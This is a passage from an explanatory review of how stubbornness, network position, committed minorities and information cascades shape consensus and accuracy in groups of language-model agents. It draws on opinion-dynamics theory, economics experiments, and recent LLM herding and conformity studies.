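| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
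| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

Teams that did not know which model was the expert fell 6.3 to 41.1% short of the last column. That standard is demanding because it requires picking out a right answer whenever any model has one, even by luck. The teams scored within 2 points of their best single model on four tests and clearly below it only in mathematics. Discussion beat a vote without discussion on every test, though with 100 questions a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

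Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using experts, not finding them. The ranking exercises support this, since naming the expert made little difference in two of the three. The five standard tests support it less well. On four of them, naming the expert closed 41 to 80% of the gap between ordinary discussion and the last column, so not knowing whom to trust was a large part of the problem. A designer could not name these experts in practice, because choosing them required the correct answers. Several of the methods for setting deference try to solve the separate problem of making agents stubborn when they are right and deferential when they are wrong, without an answer key.

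### When agreement is the goal

All of this assumes that the group is trying to find a right answer, but some tasks have none and only require the agents to make the same choice. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, studied a game in which 36 agents in a network each chose red or blue for up to 50 rounds. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. If all 36 agreed, each agent earned £0.20 for its preferred colour or £0.15 for the other one. Otherwise, no agent earned anything.

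An agent that gives up its preference in this game loses at most £0.05, while holding out can cost everyone the whole reward. Jones and colleagues counted a move as stubborn if an agent chose a different colour from most of its neighbours. Games with a higher rate of stubborn moves reached agreement less often, with a correlation of −0.44. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because the final round of a successful game cannot contain a stubborn move.

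ChatGPT 5.6-sol made the fewest stubborn moves and reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, so it also earned the most. Six open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games overall, but in only 2 of the 1,080 games played under the six conditions ChatGPT also faced. Low stubbornness was probably not the only reason for the difference, because ChatGPT's agents also passed on useful information about parts of the network their neighbours could not see.

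Even in this game, agents can be too willing to follow the majority. One network consisted of nine tightly connected clusters of four agents, with few links between clusters. On this network, ChatGPT's agents agreed in none of 30 games when they could not send messages, and in 18 of 30 when neighbours could message each other. An agent whose neighbours mostly share its colour has no reason to switch, so clusters of different colours can persist indefinitely. Jones and colleagues note that stubborn moves can help a group escape such a deadlock.

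## What one agent that never changes its mind can do

Stubbornness is most unequal when one agent has θ = 1 and all the others have θ = 0. If every agent reads every other equally, the stubbornness-weighted average gives the stubborn agent all of the influence. It also has all of the influence in any other connected network, however little attention the other agents give it.

### Why a fixed belief takes over

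Suppose one agent always keeps the belief s, and every other agent has θ = 0 and reads the stubborn agent directly or through others. Let D be the largest initial gap between any agent's belief and s, and let w be the smallest influence weight any agent gives to an agent it reads.

1. Each new belief is a weighted average of earlier ones, so no agent's gap can ever exceed D.
2. An agent that reads the stubborn agent directly gives at least weight w to a gap of zero. From the first round on, its own gap is at most (1 − w)D.
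3. An agent that reads one of those agents gives at least weight w to a gap of at most (1 − w)D, and the rest to gaps of at most D. From the second round on, its gap is at most w(1 − w)D + (1 − w)D = (1 − w²)D.
4. Repeating this step, an agent k links away from the stubborn agent has a gap of at most (1 − wᵏ)D from round k on. If the most distant agent is L links away, every gap is at most (1 − wᴸ)D after L rounds.
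5. The argument can now start again with this smaller gap. Every L rounds multiply the largest gap by at most 1 − wᴸ, which is below 1, so all gaps shrink to zero.

Abedini and colleagues use the same result to explain how a single stubborn agent can bring a group of language models to its own belief, even if the agent is neither competent nor well regarded. Its weight determines only how fast the others reach that belief.

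How quickly the ordinary agents approach the stubborn agent's position can still matter a lot. Suppose each ordinary agent gives the stubborn agent weight w and divides the rest equally among all the ordinary agents, including itself. Each round then multiplies the gap between their average position and the stubborn agent's position by 1 − w.

| Weight on the stubborn agent | Rounds to halve the gap | Gap closed after 3 rounds | Gap closed after 10 rounds |
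|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.1 | 49% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 14% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 3% | 10% |

A debate of three rounds would therefore end long before an agent with a weight of 0.01 had much effect.

*Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves that the takeover also happens in a version of the DeGroot model where agents see only one another's random yes-or-no actions, not their exact beliefs.

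The proof works the same way whether s is right or wrong.

### How position limits its influence

If the other agents keep some stubbornness, the takeover is only partial, and its extent depends on the network. Abedini and colleagues describe the other agents by their *susceptibility*, ψ, the weight that an agent's final belief gives to what it reads instead of to its own initial belief. If an agent has no extra attachment to its current belief, ψ is 1 − θ.

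In a system of N agents, the stubborn agent's share of the final average follows from how much its belief contributes to each agent's final belief. Its contribution to its own final belief is 1.

At the *centre of a star*, it is the only agent that the others read, so it contributes ψ to each of them. Its share is

[1 + (N − 1)ψ]/N.

In a *complete network*, let w be the weight each other agent gives it, and y its contribution to each of their final beliefs. They read it directly and also read one another, so y = ψ[w + (1 − w)y]. Solving for y gives a share of

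[1 + (N − 1)y]/N, with y = ψw/[1 − ψ(1 − w)].

At the *edge of a star*, it can reach the others only through the central agent, which gives it weight w. If it contributes c to the central agent's belief, it contributes ψc to each of the other N − 2. Its share is

[1 + c + (N − 2)ψc]/N, with c = ψw/[1 − ψ²(1 − w)].

With six agents and equal weights, w is 1/5. The table shows the stubborn agent's share for several values of ψ.

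| Susceptibility of the others | Centre of a star | Complete network | Edge of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the agent takes over completely. When the agent is not at the centre of the network, even a little stubbornness in the others prevents most of this takeover. At ψ = 0.8, the others give only a fifth of the weight to their own initial beliefs, but the agent's share in a complete network falls from 1 to 0.54. The others reuse their initial beliefs in every round, so the effect accumulates.

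A trained-in prior protects the group from a takeover in a similar way, because the more weight agents give the prior, the less they give their peers. The prior acts like a second fully stubborn agent that everyone reads. This helps accuracy only if the prior favours the right answer.

The shares can lead to very different votes. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the five ordinary agents each start with a belief of 0.8 in the right one, while the stubborn agent has a belief of 0 in it. With ψ = 0.5, a stubborn agent at the centre lowers all five to 0.40, so the group votes unanimously for the wrong answer. The five end at 0.67 in a complete network, and at 0.70 or 0.75 with the stubborn agent at the edge. In both cases the group votes five to one for the right answer.

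A larger group dilutes the stubborn agent's influence, but only slightly when that agent is at the centre of a star. With ψ = 0.5 and equal weights, going from four agents to eight lowers its influence from 0.44 to 0.23 in a complete network and from 0.35 to 0.17 at the edge of a star. At the centre, its influence falls only from 0.63 to 0.56 and never drops below 0.5, because each new agent reads only the central agent. Dilution is also limited if the stubborn agent keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention as the group grows. With a share of 0.2, its influence in a complete network never falls below 0.17.

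### An agent assigned a wrong answer

In their main experiment, Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with groups of six agents, one of which kept an assigned wrong answer for ten rounds. They used 100 questions on everyday reasoning and 100 on software tools, but counted only those that all the ordinary agents ended up answering correctly when the group had no stubborn agent. On these questions, they measured how often an ordinary agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one.

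That happened 65% of the time when the stubborn agent was at the centre of a star network, 33% in a complete network and 24% when it was at the edge of a star. The rate averaged about 4% in runs without a stubborn agent.

These rates are close to the shares calculated for ψ = 0.5 (0.58, 0.31 and 0.23), but this does not confirm the formulas. A share measures how much one agent's initial belief contributes to the final average, while the rate measures how often answers changed. A small shift in belief can change an undecided agent's answer, and a large shift can leave a confident agent's answer unchanged. The value 0.5 is also only an illustration, not an estimate from the experiment.

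The shares include the stubborn agent's own belief, while the rates count only the other agents. If we exclude that belief, the stubborn agent's average contribution to the others' beliefs is 0.50 at the centre, 0.17 in a complete network and 0.08 at the edge. The order still matches the experiment, but the numbers are no longer close.

The order was the same for all six language models, although their rates differed widely. The table shows the rates averaged over both question sets and all settings of the ordinary agents.

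| Model | Centre of a star | Complete network | Edge of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |

The centre is a powerful position partly because the other five agents cannot read each other's responses. Even if all five start with the right answer, none of them sees another agent give it. The central agent can also pass on an error that started elsewhere. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, the stubborn agent was at the edge and the other five all started with the right answer. The central agent adopted the wrong answer in the first round, the remaining four followed in the second, and the group stayed wrong until the end.

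Making the ordinary agents less ready to defer usually protected them. When they deferred moderately instead of readily, the average rate fell from 80% to 51% with the stubborn agent at the centre, from 38% to 27% in a complete network, and from 31% to 17% at the edge. Having them argue more firmly for their own answers also lowered the rate, but by less.

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 mini were exceptions. When they became less deferential in a complete network, their rates rose, from about 5% to 14% for GPT-OSS-120B and from about 3% to 16% for GPT-5 mini. In a star with the stubborn agent at the centre, the same change lowered their rates, from 95% to 21% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 83% to 47% for GPT-5 mini.

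The formulas cannot explain this reversal, because in them lower susceptibility always reduces the stubborn agent's influence. These agents may have followed the majority. In a complete network, a deferential agent sees several right answers and one wrong one, so following the majority keeps it right, but in a star it sees only the wrong answer. Deference can therefore protect a group from a single stubborn agent if its members see enough independent right answers.

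Adding agents also generally lowered the rates. Abedini and colleagues compared groups of four to eight agents and found that the benefit was smallest when the stubborn agent was at the centre, as the formulas predict. Reducing the weight that others give the stubborn agent would also help, but it requires a way to identify that agent.

The design can show only the benefits of resisting peers, because the stubborn agent was always wrong and the group could otherwise answer the questions. If the stubborn agent had been the only one with the right answer, the same resistance would have kept the others from correcting their mistake.

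### When agents copy answers

Agents often exchange definite answers instead of probabilities. The *voter model* from statistical physics describes this simply. Each agent holds one of two answers, and at every step a randomly chosen agent copies the answer of a randomly chosen neighbour.

If no agent is stubborn and all agents have the same number of neighbours, the probability that the group eventually agrees on an answer equals the share of agents that started with it. An answer that starts with one agent out of six therefore has a one in six chance of winning. If that agent never switches, its answer always wins in a finite connected group, because a run of copying eventually spreads it to everyone and leaves no other answer to copy.

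Physicists call an agent with a fixed preference a *zealot*. However, *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the zealots in early voter models were biased rather than fully committed. For example, the single zealot in Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (2003) can adopt the other answer from a neighbour, but it tends to switch back on its own.

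Mobilia placed this zealot in an infinite grid. On a line or a flat grid, its answer eventually spreads to every agent, though very slowly on the flat grid. In three dimensions, its influence declines with distance and its answer never spreads to the whole population. This is because an agent's answer can be traced back through the agents it was copied from, and this path is a random walk. On a line or a flat grid, the walk is certain to reach the zealot, but in three dimensions it may never do so.

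Two camps of fixed agents produce a different result. In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007), Mobilia, Petersen and Redner studied agents that never switch. In a complete network, the average share of agents giving an answer settles at that answer's share among the fixed agents. If two fixed agents hold the wrong answer and one holds the right one, on average two-thirds of the group will end up wrong, regardless of how many other agents there are or what they first thought. This is the voter model's version of the stubbornness-weighted average, with θ = 1 for the fixed agents and 0 for the rest.

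The group also keeps fluctuating around that average. With one fixed agent on each side of a large group, every split is equally likely, so the result of a majority vote depends on when it takes place. With 50 on each side, the split usually stays within 10 percentage points of even. The size of these fluctuations depends on the number of fixed agents rather than their share of the group, so a few can prevent a stable majority even in a very large group.

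*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) also finds that opinions keep fluctuating and disagreement persists when stubborn agents hold different opinions. It identifies conditions under which stubborn agents influence most of the other agents about equally, regardless of where those others are in the network, though the stubborn agents' own positions in the network can still matter. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) credits Yildiz and colleagues (2013) with studying where best to place stubborn agents in the voter model.

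### When a minority has to reach a threshold

In the voter model, one fixed agent is enough to win over a group with no fixed opponents. In other models, a committed minority has little effect until it reaches a certain size. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) reports a threshold of about 10% of agents in a model where an agent can hold both answers at once.

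In each step of the model, a speaker states one of the answers it holds. If the listener does not hold that answer, the listener adds it. If the listener already holds it, both agents drop the other answer. At the start, every agent holds answer B except a committed minority that always holds A.

An ordinary agent that hears A once therefore holds both answers, and it usually has to hear A again before it hears B to switch to A. With a minority of 5%, the next message at the start is B about 95% of the time, so exchanges between ordinary agents favour whichever answer is already more common. In the voter model, these exchanges cancel out on average, so even one fixed agent can gradually shift the group.

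Above the threshold, the time to full agreement on A grows only with the logarithm of the population's size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so in a large population the minority effectively never wins. The share of the population that holds only B drops abruptly, from about 65% just below the threshold to zero just above it.

The threshold also depends on how often the committed agents speak. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had some agents communicate more often than others. A committed minority made up of the most active agents needed about a tenth as many members to win as a randomly chosen minority did. Divisions between communities made it harder for a minority to win.

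Memory matters too. Suppose the agents in a large group meet at random, and each ordinary agent gives the answer it met most often in its last three encounters. If x is the share of encounters with the minority's answer, an ordinary agent gives that answer with probability 3x² − 2x³, the same formula as for a majority of three voters. With a committed share p, the group can settle only where

x = p + (1 − p)(3x² − 2x³).

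If p is below 1/9, or about 11%, this equation has a solution at which most agents keep the old answer. Above 1/9, the only solution is x = 1, so the whole group switches. If agents use their last five encounters, the threshold rises to about 17%, because an agent with a longer memory is less likely to have met mostly committed agents by chance.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked for such thresholds among language models. Agents met in pairs, and each chose one of two letters as a name. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see its last few encounters. Once the whole population had agreed on a name, some agents began to use the other one every time.

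The number of committed agents needed to change the name varied greatly. In the table, the favoured name is the one each model's populations chose more often when they started with no history.

| Model | Population | Needed to replace the favoured name | Needed to replace the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
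| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A model's preference for one name can make a population easier to switch in one direction than the other. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B chose the favoured name in all 40 runs without committed agents. When Ashery and colleagues started them on the other name, they switched to the favoured one without any committed agents. Claude's preference was weaker, at 26 of 40 runs, and its threshold for switching was the same in both directions.

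Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this preference, because none of the four models picked either name significantly more often than the other in its first choice. The preference appeared only as agents responded to their histories of matches and mismatches, so it is not simply a bias toward one letter learned in training.

The percentages are not fully comparable between models. Llama-3-70B agents remembered three encounters and the others remembered five, which may partly explain Llama-3-70B's lower thresholds. For the other three models, Ashery and colleagues also required the change to happen within 30 population rounds, so they counted a minority as too small if it would have succeeded more slowly. They ran each condition only ten times, or three times for Llama-3-70B.

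Neither name was right or wrong, so these experiments do not measure accuracy. If the same pattern holds for factual questions, a very small minority could spread an error that the model already tends towards, but correcting that error might take a much larger minority.

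## Information cascades when agents answer in sequence

A group can settle on a wrong answer even if no agent is committed to it. When each agent answers once, after reading all earlier answers, two early mistakes can mislead everyone who follows, even if every agent reasons correctly. Economists call this an *information cascade*, in which agents follow their predecessors regardless of their own evidence. Two papers introduced the concept in 1992: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

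### The model, one agent at a time

In the version by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, there are two possible answers, equally likely at the start. Each agent receives a private *signal*, a piece of evidence that points to the right answer with probability p greater than one half. Errors in the signals are independent. Each agent sees all earlier answers but not the signals behind them, and gives the answer that is more likely to be right. We assume here that an agent follows its own signal when the evidence is evenly balanced, as Haddadan and Gao (2026) do in *Social Learning of Ranking*.

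1. Agent 1 has only its own signal, so it gives the answer the signal points to.
2. Agent 2 can infer agent 1's signal. If its own signal agrees, it gives the same answer. If not, the two signals cancel out and it follows its own. Either way, its answer reveals its signal.
3. If the first two answers differ, they cancel out, and agent 3 is in the same position as agent 1. If they agree, agent 3 gives the same answer whatever its own signal, because one opposing signal cannot outweigh two.
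4. Agent 4 knows this, so it learns nothing from agent 3's answer. It faces the same balance of evidence as agent 3 did, and it also copies. So does every later agent.

A cascade therefore starts as soon as one answer leads by two. To find how often it is right, take the agents in pairs. Both members of a pair have the right signal with probability p², and both have the wrong one with probability (1 − p)². Otherwise their answers cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The cascade is therefore right with probability

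p² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

With p = 0.7, this is 0.49/0.58, or 84.5%. Cascades also start quickly. On average, about 3.4 agents reveal their signals before one begins, and the chance that none has begun after ten agents is 1.3%. The table compares the nth agent in the sequence with a majority vote among n independent agents.

| Position in the sequence, or number of voters | Agent at that position is right | Independent majority is right |
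|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 83.7% |
| 7 | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| 11 | 84.3% | 92.2% |
| 21 | 84.5% | 97.4% |

The sequence stops improving because new signals stop reaching the later agents. If a thousand agents in a row give the same answer, their agreement provides no more evidence than a lead of two independent votes. The order of the signals also matters, since all thousand agents give the wrong answer if the first two signals are wrong, even when the next 998 are right.

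In Banerjee's model, the answer can be any number between 0 and 1, and only an exact match earns a reward. Some agents have no signal. The others have one that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they cannot tell which. A predecessor's number has some chance of being exactly right, whereas a number slightly above or below it has almost none. Agents therefore copy the exact number, and early agents can lead the whole group to a wrong answer.

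*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes how a better-informed first agent can make the group less accurate. Suppose agent 1 is right 71% of the time, the others are right 70% of the time, and everyone knows this. Agent 2 then copies agent 1 even when its own signal disagrees, and so does every later agent. The whole sequence is therefore right 71% of the time, over 13 percentage points less than if agent 1 had been no better than the rest. According to the Talmud, judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this danger.

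In the two-answer model, a cascade can start only because agents report an answer without a probability. If each agent reported an exact probability, a third agent that had seen two right answers would put 92.7% on that answer if its own signal agreed and 70% if it didn't. Later agents could infer its signal from that number and keep learning. But this works only if the reported probabilities are accurate, and in Hu and Qu's experiments they were not. Agents could also share the signals themselves, and later agents that saw all the earlier signals would become almost certain of the right answer.

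### What a stubborn agent does for those after it

A stubborn agent can give later agents new evidence during a cascade by reporting its own signal, provided they know that it always does so. This lowers the stubborn agent's own accuracy from 84.5% to 70%.

Suppose one answer leads by two and a stubborn agent speaks next. With p = 0.7, its signal agrees with the leading answer 64% of the time. The lead then grows to three, and the leading answer is 92.7% likely to be right. Otherwise, the lead falls to one, the next agent follows its own signal again, and the group keeps learning until a new lead of two appears. On average across both cases, agents far down the sequence are right 89.7% of the time instead of 84.5%. The gain builds up slowly, but after about five more agents it offsets the stubborn agent's own loss in accuracy.

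None of this works if the other agents assume the stubborn agent is an ordinary one. They would then dismiss its agreement as copying and might dismiss its disagreement as a mistake.

Whether agents should be stubborn depends on how many come after them and on whether the designer uses all the answers or only the last. Suppose the first ten agents are known to report their own signals, and the rest reason as before. In a sequence of 100, the later agents approach 93.7% accuracy, and the average over all 100 rises from 84.0% to 91.2%. In a sequence of 12, the average falls from 80.3% to 73.7%, because only two agents benefit. But if the designer uses only the twelfth agent's answer, accuracy still rises, from 84.3% to 92.2%. The best arrangement in this model therefore has early agents report their own signals and late agents defer to earlier answers.

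Haddadan and Gao show that a few stubborn agents also help with a harder task, finding the best of n items. Each agent compares one pair of items after seeing how earlier agents ranked that pair. A cascade soon forms for every pair, and some pairs stay in the wrong order however many agents compare them. Combining many pairs can still place the top items on a shortlist, but Haddadan and Gao prove that with ordinary agents, a shorter list has a lower chance of success. If the algorithm can consult a very small number of stubborn agents at chosen moments, the list can stay the same length regardless of the number of items.

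### Overconfidence and condescension

An agent does not have to be fully stubborn to help the others. It may be enough that it slightly overrates its own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues show this with a version of the model in which agents settle ties by tossing a coin. Agent 2 then sometimes copies agent 1 only because of the coin, and agent 3 cannot tell whether the two answers represent two signals or one. The probability of a correct cascade is lower, at

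p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

which is 75.3% for p = 0.7. If agent 2 thinks its signal is slightly better than it is, it never tosses the coin, and its answer always reveals its signal. As long as the others know about this habit, that one change raises the probability of a correct cascade to 80.6%. If every agent facing a tie behaves this way, the probability is the 84.5% calculated above. The overconfident agents lose nothing, because either answer is equally likely to be right when the evidence is tied.

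Bernardo and Welch developed the idea in 2001 with a model in which some agents, whom they call entrepreneurs, are overconfident and give too little weight to what others have done. They relied mostly on numerical calculations and concluded that moderate overconfidence benefits the group.

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, prove a similar result for agents that judge their own evidence correctly but underrate everyone else's, a bias they call condescension. In their model, signals vary in strength, and occasionally an agent receives one strong enough to overturn any herd. The parameter α describes how rare such signals are. If α = 1, evidence that leaves a tenth as much doubt is about ten times as rare, and if α = 2, it is about a hundred times as rare. Condescending agents overestimate α for the others.

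The outcome depends on the gap between the α they believe in and the true one:

- If the gap is between 0 and 1, all but a limited number of agents give the right answer, and the expected number of wrong answers is finite even in an endless sequence.
- If the gap is 1 or more, agents trust their predecessors so little that no herd ever lasts. Both answers keep appearing forever, even after overwhelming evidence for one of them.
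- If the gap is negative, agents overrate the others, and a wrong herd can last forever.

For example, if the true α is 2, a belief of 2.5 leads to the first outcome, 3 to the second and 1.5 to the third. In this model, agents with an exactly correct belief eventually settle on the right answer, but when α is 1 or more, the expected number of wrong answers before they do is infinite. Mild condescension works better than an exactly correct belief because each agent reveals more of what it knows, although the agent itself becomes slightly less accurate. The theorem applies to infinite sequences, so it does not give the right amount of condescension for a group of ten.

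### What people do

Anderson and Holt tested the cascade model in the laboratory in 1997. Participants took turns guessing an unknown state, each after seeing a private signal and all earlier guesses. In 2010 Weizsäcker pooled 13 studies with this design and found that people gave too much weight to their own signals and often failed to copy earlier guesses when copying would have earned them more.

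Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, argue that the design may produce this bias. After the first few positions, following the others is usually the better choice, so almost any mistake looks like too much trust in one's own signal. The researchers therefore made each of four players choose between drawing a ball from a hidden urn and seeing the earlier guesses. The urn held either two black balls and one red or two red and one black, and each player then guessed which.

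In theory, the first three players should draw a ball, and only the fourth should look at earlier players' guesses. But many people chose to see the guesses at position three, where the two guesses might contradict each other. That left fewer independent signals for the fourth player. Some players also guessed against the information they had chosen, which made the guesses even less reliable. Given how people played, drawing a ball was the better choice at every position, yet a majority at positions three and four preferred the guesses. The same bias can therefore help or harm a group, depending on how much information the earlier answers contain. Duffy and colleagues also found that some people always chose the guesses and others never did.

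### Models that know how good their evidence is

*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) proves that cascades are certain among agents that apply Bayes' rule exactly. In each agent, a language model reads a text and a separate program updates the probabilities. The paper also presents a controller that delays herding by weighing the gain in accuracy against the drawbacks of having agents reveal their private observations. The proof relies on the separate program to apply Bayes' rule. Ordinary language models have no such program and may give too much or too little weight to what they read.

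*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) measures these weights in nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose between two diagnoses, two verdicts or two kinds of investment. The prompt gave it one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers, and stated how accurate the clue and the advisers were. In each task, the clue and each adviser were equally accurate. Bayes' rule prescribes a weight of 1, and a higher weight means the model overreacts.

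| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on own clue | Weight on each adviser | Model follows its own clue when the evidence is tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

The models overweighted the advisers only in the legal task, where every signal was weak. When the signals were stronger, the models underweighted all of them. Whether the prompt described the advisers as humans or AI systems made no difference.

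The paper interprets this as a shift from weighing evidence to following the crowd when uncertainty is high. A simpler reading is that the models reacted too little to the stated accuracy. Giving a weight of 1.55 to an adviser who is right 55% of the time amounts to treating that adviser as right 58% of the time. In the medical and investment tasks, the models treated advisers with accuracies of 66.7% and 70% as if they were right 61% and 65% of the time, so the perceived accuracies were closer together than the stated ones. Each accuracy level also used a different scenario, so the legal wording could have caused some of the difference.

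The weights still affect when a cascade starts in a sequence. In the legal task, one opposing adviser outweighs the model's own clue, so agents with these average weights would copy the first answer. They would be right 55% of the time, compared with 60% if they started copying only when one answer had a lead of two. In the investment task, the model's own clue outweighs one adviser but not two, so a cascade would start at a lead of two, as in the theory.

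Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, found even less copying in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment in which 32 financial professionals had traded an asset worth either 0 or 100, replacing the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In each of eight periods, one agent saw the list of earlier trades and a signal that was right 70% of the time, then traded. Whether copying made sense depended on how the price moved. If the price already reflects everything that earlier trades reveal, a trader should always follow its own signal. If the price never moves, the situation matches the cascade model, and a trader should copy once buys or sells lead by two.

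| Price | Models follow their own signal | Professionals follow their own signal | Decisions in which copying would have paid the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects all earlier trades | 61% | 46% | 0% |
| Moves very little | 97% | 51% | 37% |
| Fixed at 50 | 99.65% | not tested | 38% |

With a fixed price, the models almost never copied, although copying would have been the better choice in more than a third of their decisions. Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", but in this case it was a mistake for the individual agent.

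The models' written explanations indicate why. In nearly two-thirds of them, the agent worked out the asset's value from its own signal alone, as 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Only 10 to 24% mentioned earlier trades or the market trend. Valuing the asset this way also explains why, in the first row, the models traded in one direction regardless of their signal in 9% of decisions, always against the trend. An agent that values the asset at 70 at most will sell at a price of 80, even if the price is high because earlier traders had good signals.

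When the prompt stated that copying was optimal, the models usually copied. With the fixed price, copying was optimal in 51% of all decisions, and the models copied in most of these (44% of all decisions). They could therefore follow such advice, but they rarely worked out for themselves that copying was optimal.

These agents are far too condescending, in Arieli and colleagues' terms. No cascade can start among them, but they also learn nothing from each other, so each is still right 70% of the time. Because their answers stay independent, someone outside the sequence could combine them in a vote and be right much more often.

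### Models that choose songs

The largest experiment on sequences of language models suggests the opposite. It follows the 2006 Music Lab study, in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. In some of the separate online "worlds", participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. Success in those worlds was more unequal than when people chose independently, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

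*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 168,480 agents based on 13 models. Each agent had a made-up persona with favourite genres. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, the 1,440 agents in a baseline world saw nothing about others' choices. In eight other worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations every song had so far. In another eight, the titles also appeared in order of popularity.

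The counts shifted recommendations away from the baseline in all 13 models. Hashemi and colleagues measured the shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Averaged over the models, the divergence was about nine times as large as in the human data when agents saw only the counts, and about four times as large when the titles were also ordered by popularity. With that ordering, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B's was more than eight times as large.

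Early choices had a lasting effect. For every model, with ordered titles, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the baseline world did. With counts alone, this held for 12 of the 13 models but not for people. More capable models herded less. Scores on a general capability index correlated with divergence at −0.85 with ordered titles and −0.55 with counts alone, although the second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance.

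An early lead does less damage if later choices correct it. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the baseline ranking. Among people, the later half was closer to the baseline in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with counts alone and from 0.58 to 0.66 with ordered titles. Among the models, the direction of change varied, and with ordered titles the average change was close to zero. Even when a model was less prone to herding, its population did not always correct itself, though it might have done so over a longer sequence.

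The comparison with people is rough because people heard the music, could sample as many songs as they liked, and downloaded songs, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. People also favoured certain screen positions even when no counts were shown, which few of the models did. Some apparent human herding may therefore be a preference for the top of the list, in which case the real gap between people and models is larger.

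### Why the experiments disagree

Model capability cannot explain why the models followed one another when choosing songs but not when trading. The trading experiment used fairly old models, and in the music experiment the weaker models herded most. Three differences between the tasks are more likely causes.

One difference is that the trading prompt stated the quality of each agent's own evidence. An agent told that its signal is right 70% of the time can calculate a value in one line, but inferring other agents' evidence from earlier trades takes several steps. An agent choosing four songs from 48 unfamiliar titles has almost no evidence of its own, and the count is the only number it sees. The legal task in the nine-model study fits this pattern, since the models relied most on others when their own clue was weakest.

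The music experiment also differs from the cascade model in that choosing a song is a matter of taste, whereas the cascade model assumes that all agents are looking for a right answer. The experiment therefore shows that the language models gave up independent judgement, but it does not show that they became less accurate. The agents also had no reward for judging independently.

The third is feedback from accumulating counts. In the cascade model, an agent knows that most answers after a lead of two are copies and ignores them. A bare count does not distinguish copies from independent choices. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that models respond to the number of people who did something as well as to their share. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but did so far more often when 20 of 100 had. Agents could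 therefore become more likely to choose a popular song as its recommendations accumulated, even if its share of recommendations stayed the same. In the trading experiment, counts stayed small because an agent saw at most seven earlier trades.

Popularity also determined which songs the agents read, so a song that no agent picked could not get recommendations, however good it was. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs instead of four, recommendations stayed closer to the baseline, though the main pattern remained.

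Herding also depends on how agents learn one another's opinions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) revisits an experiment in which a prompt told a model how many peers had chosen each option. When agents instead had to infer opinions from conversation, herding fell sharply, and in some set-ups it disappeared. This may be partly because strong models identified the original prompt as a test of conformity. No experiment has varied stated accuracy, taste and visible counts one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

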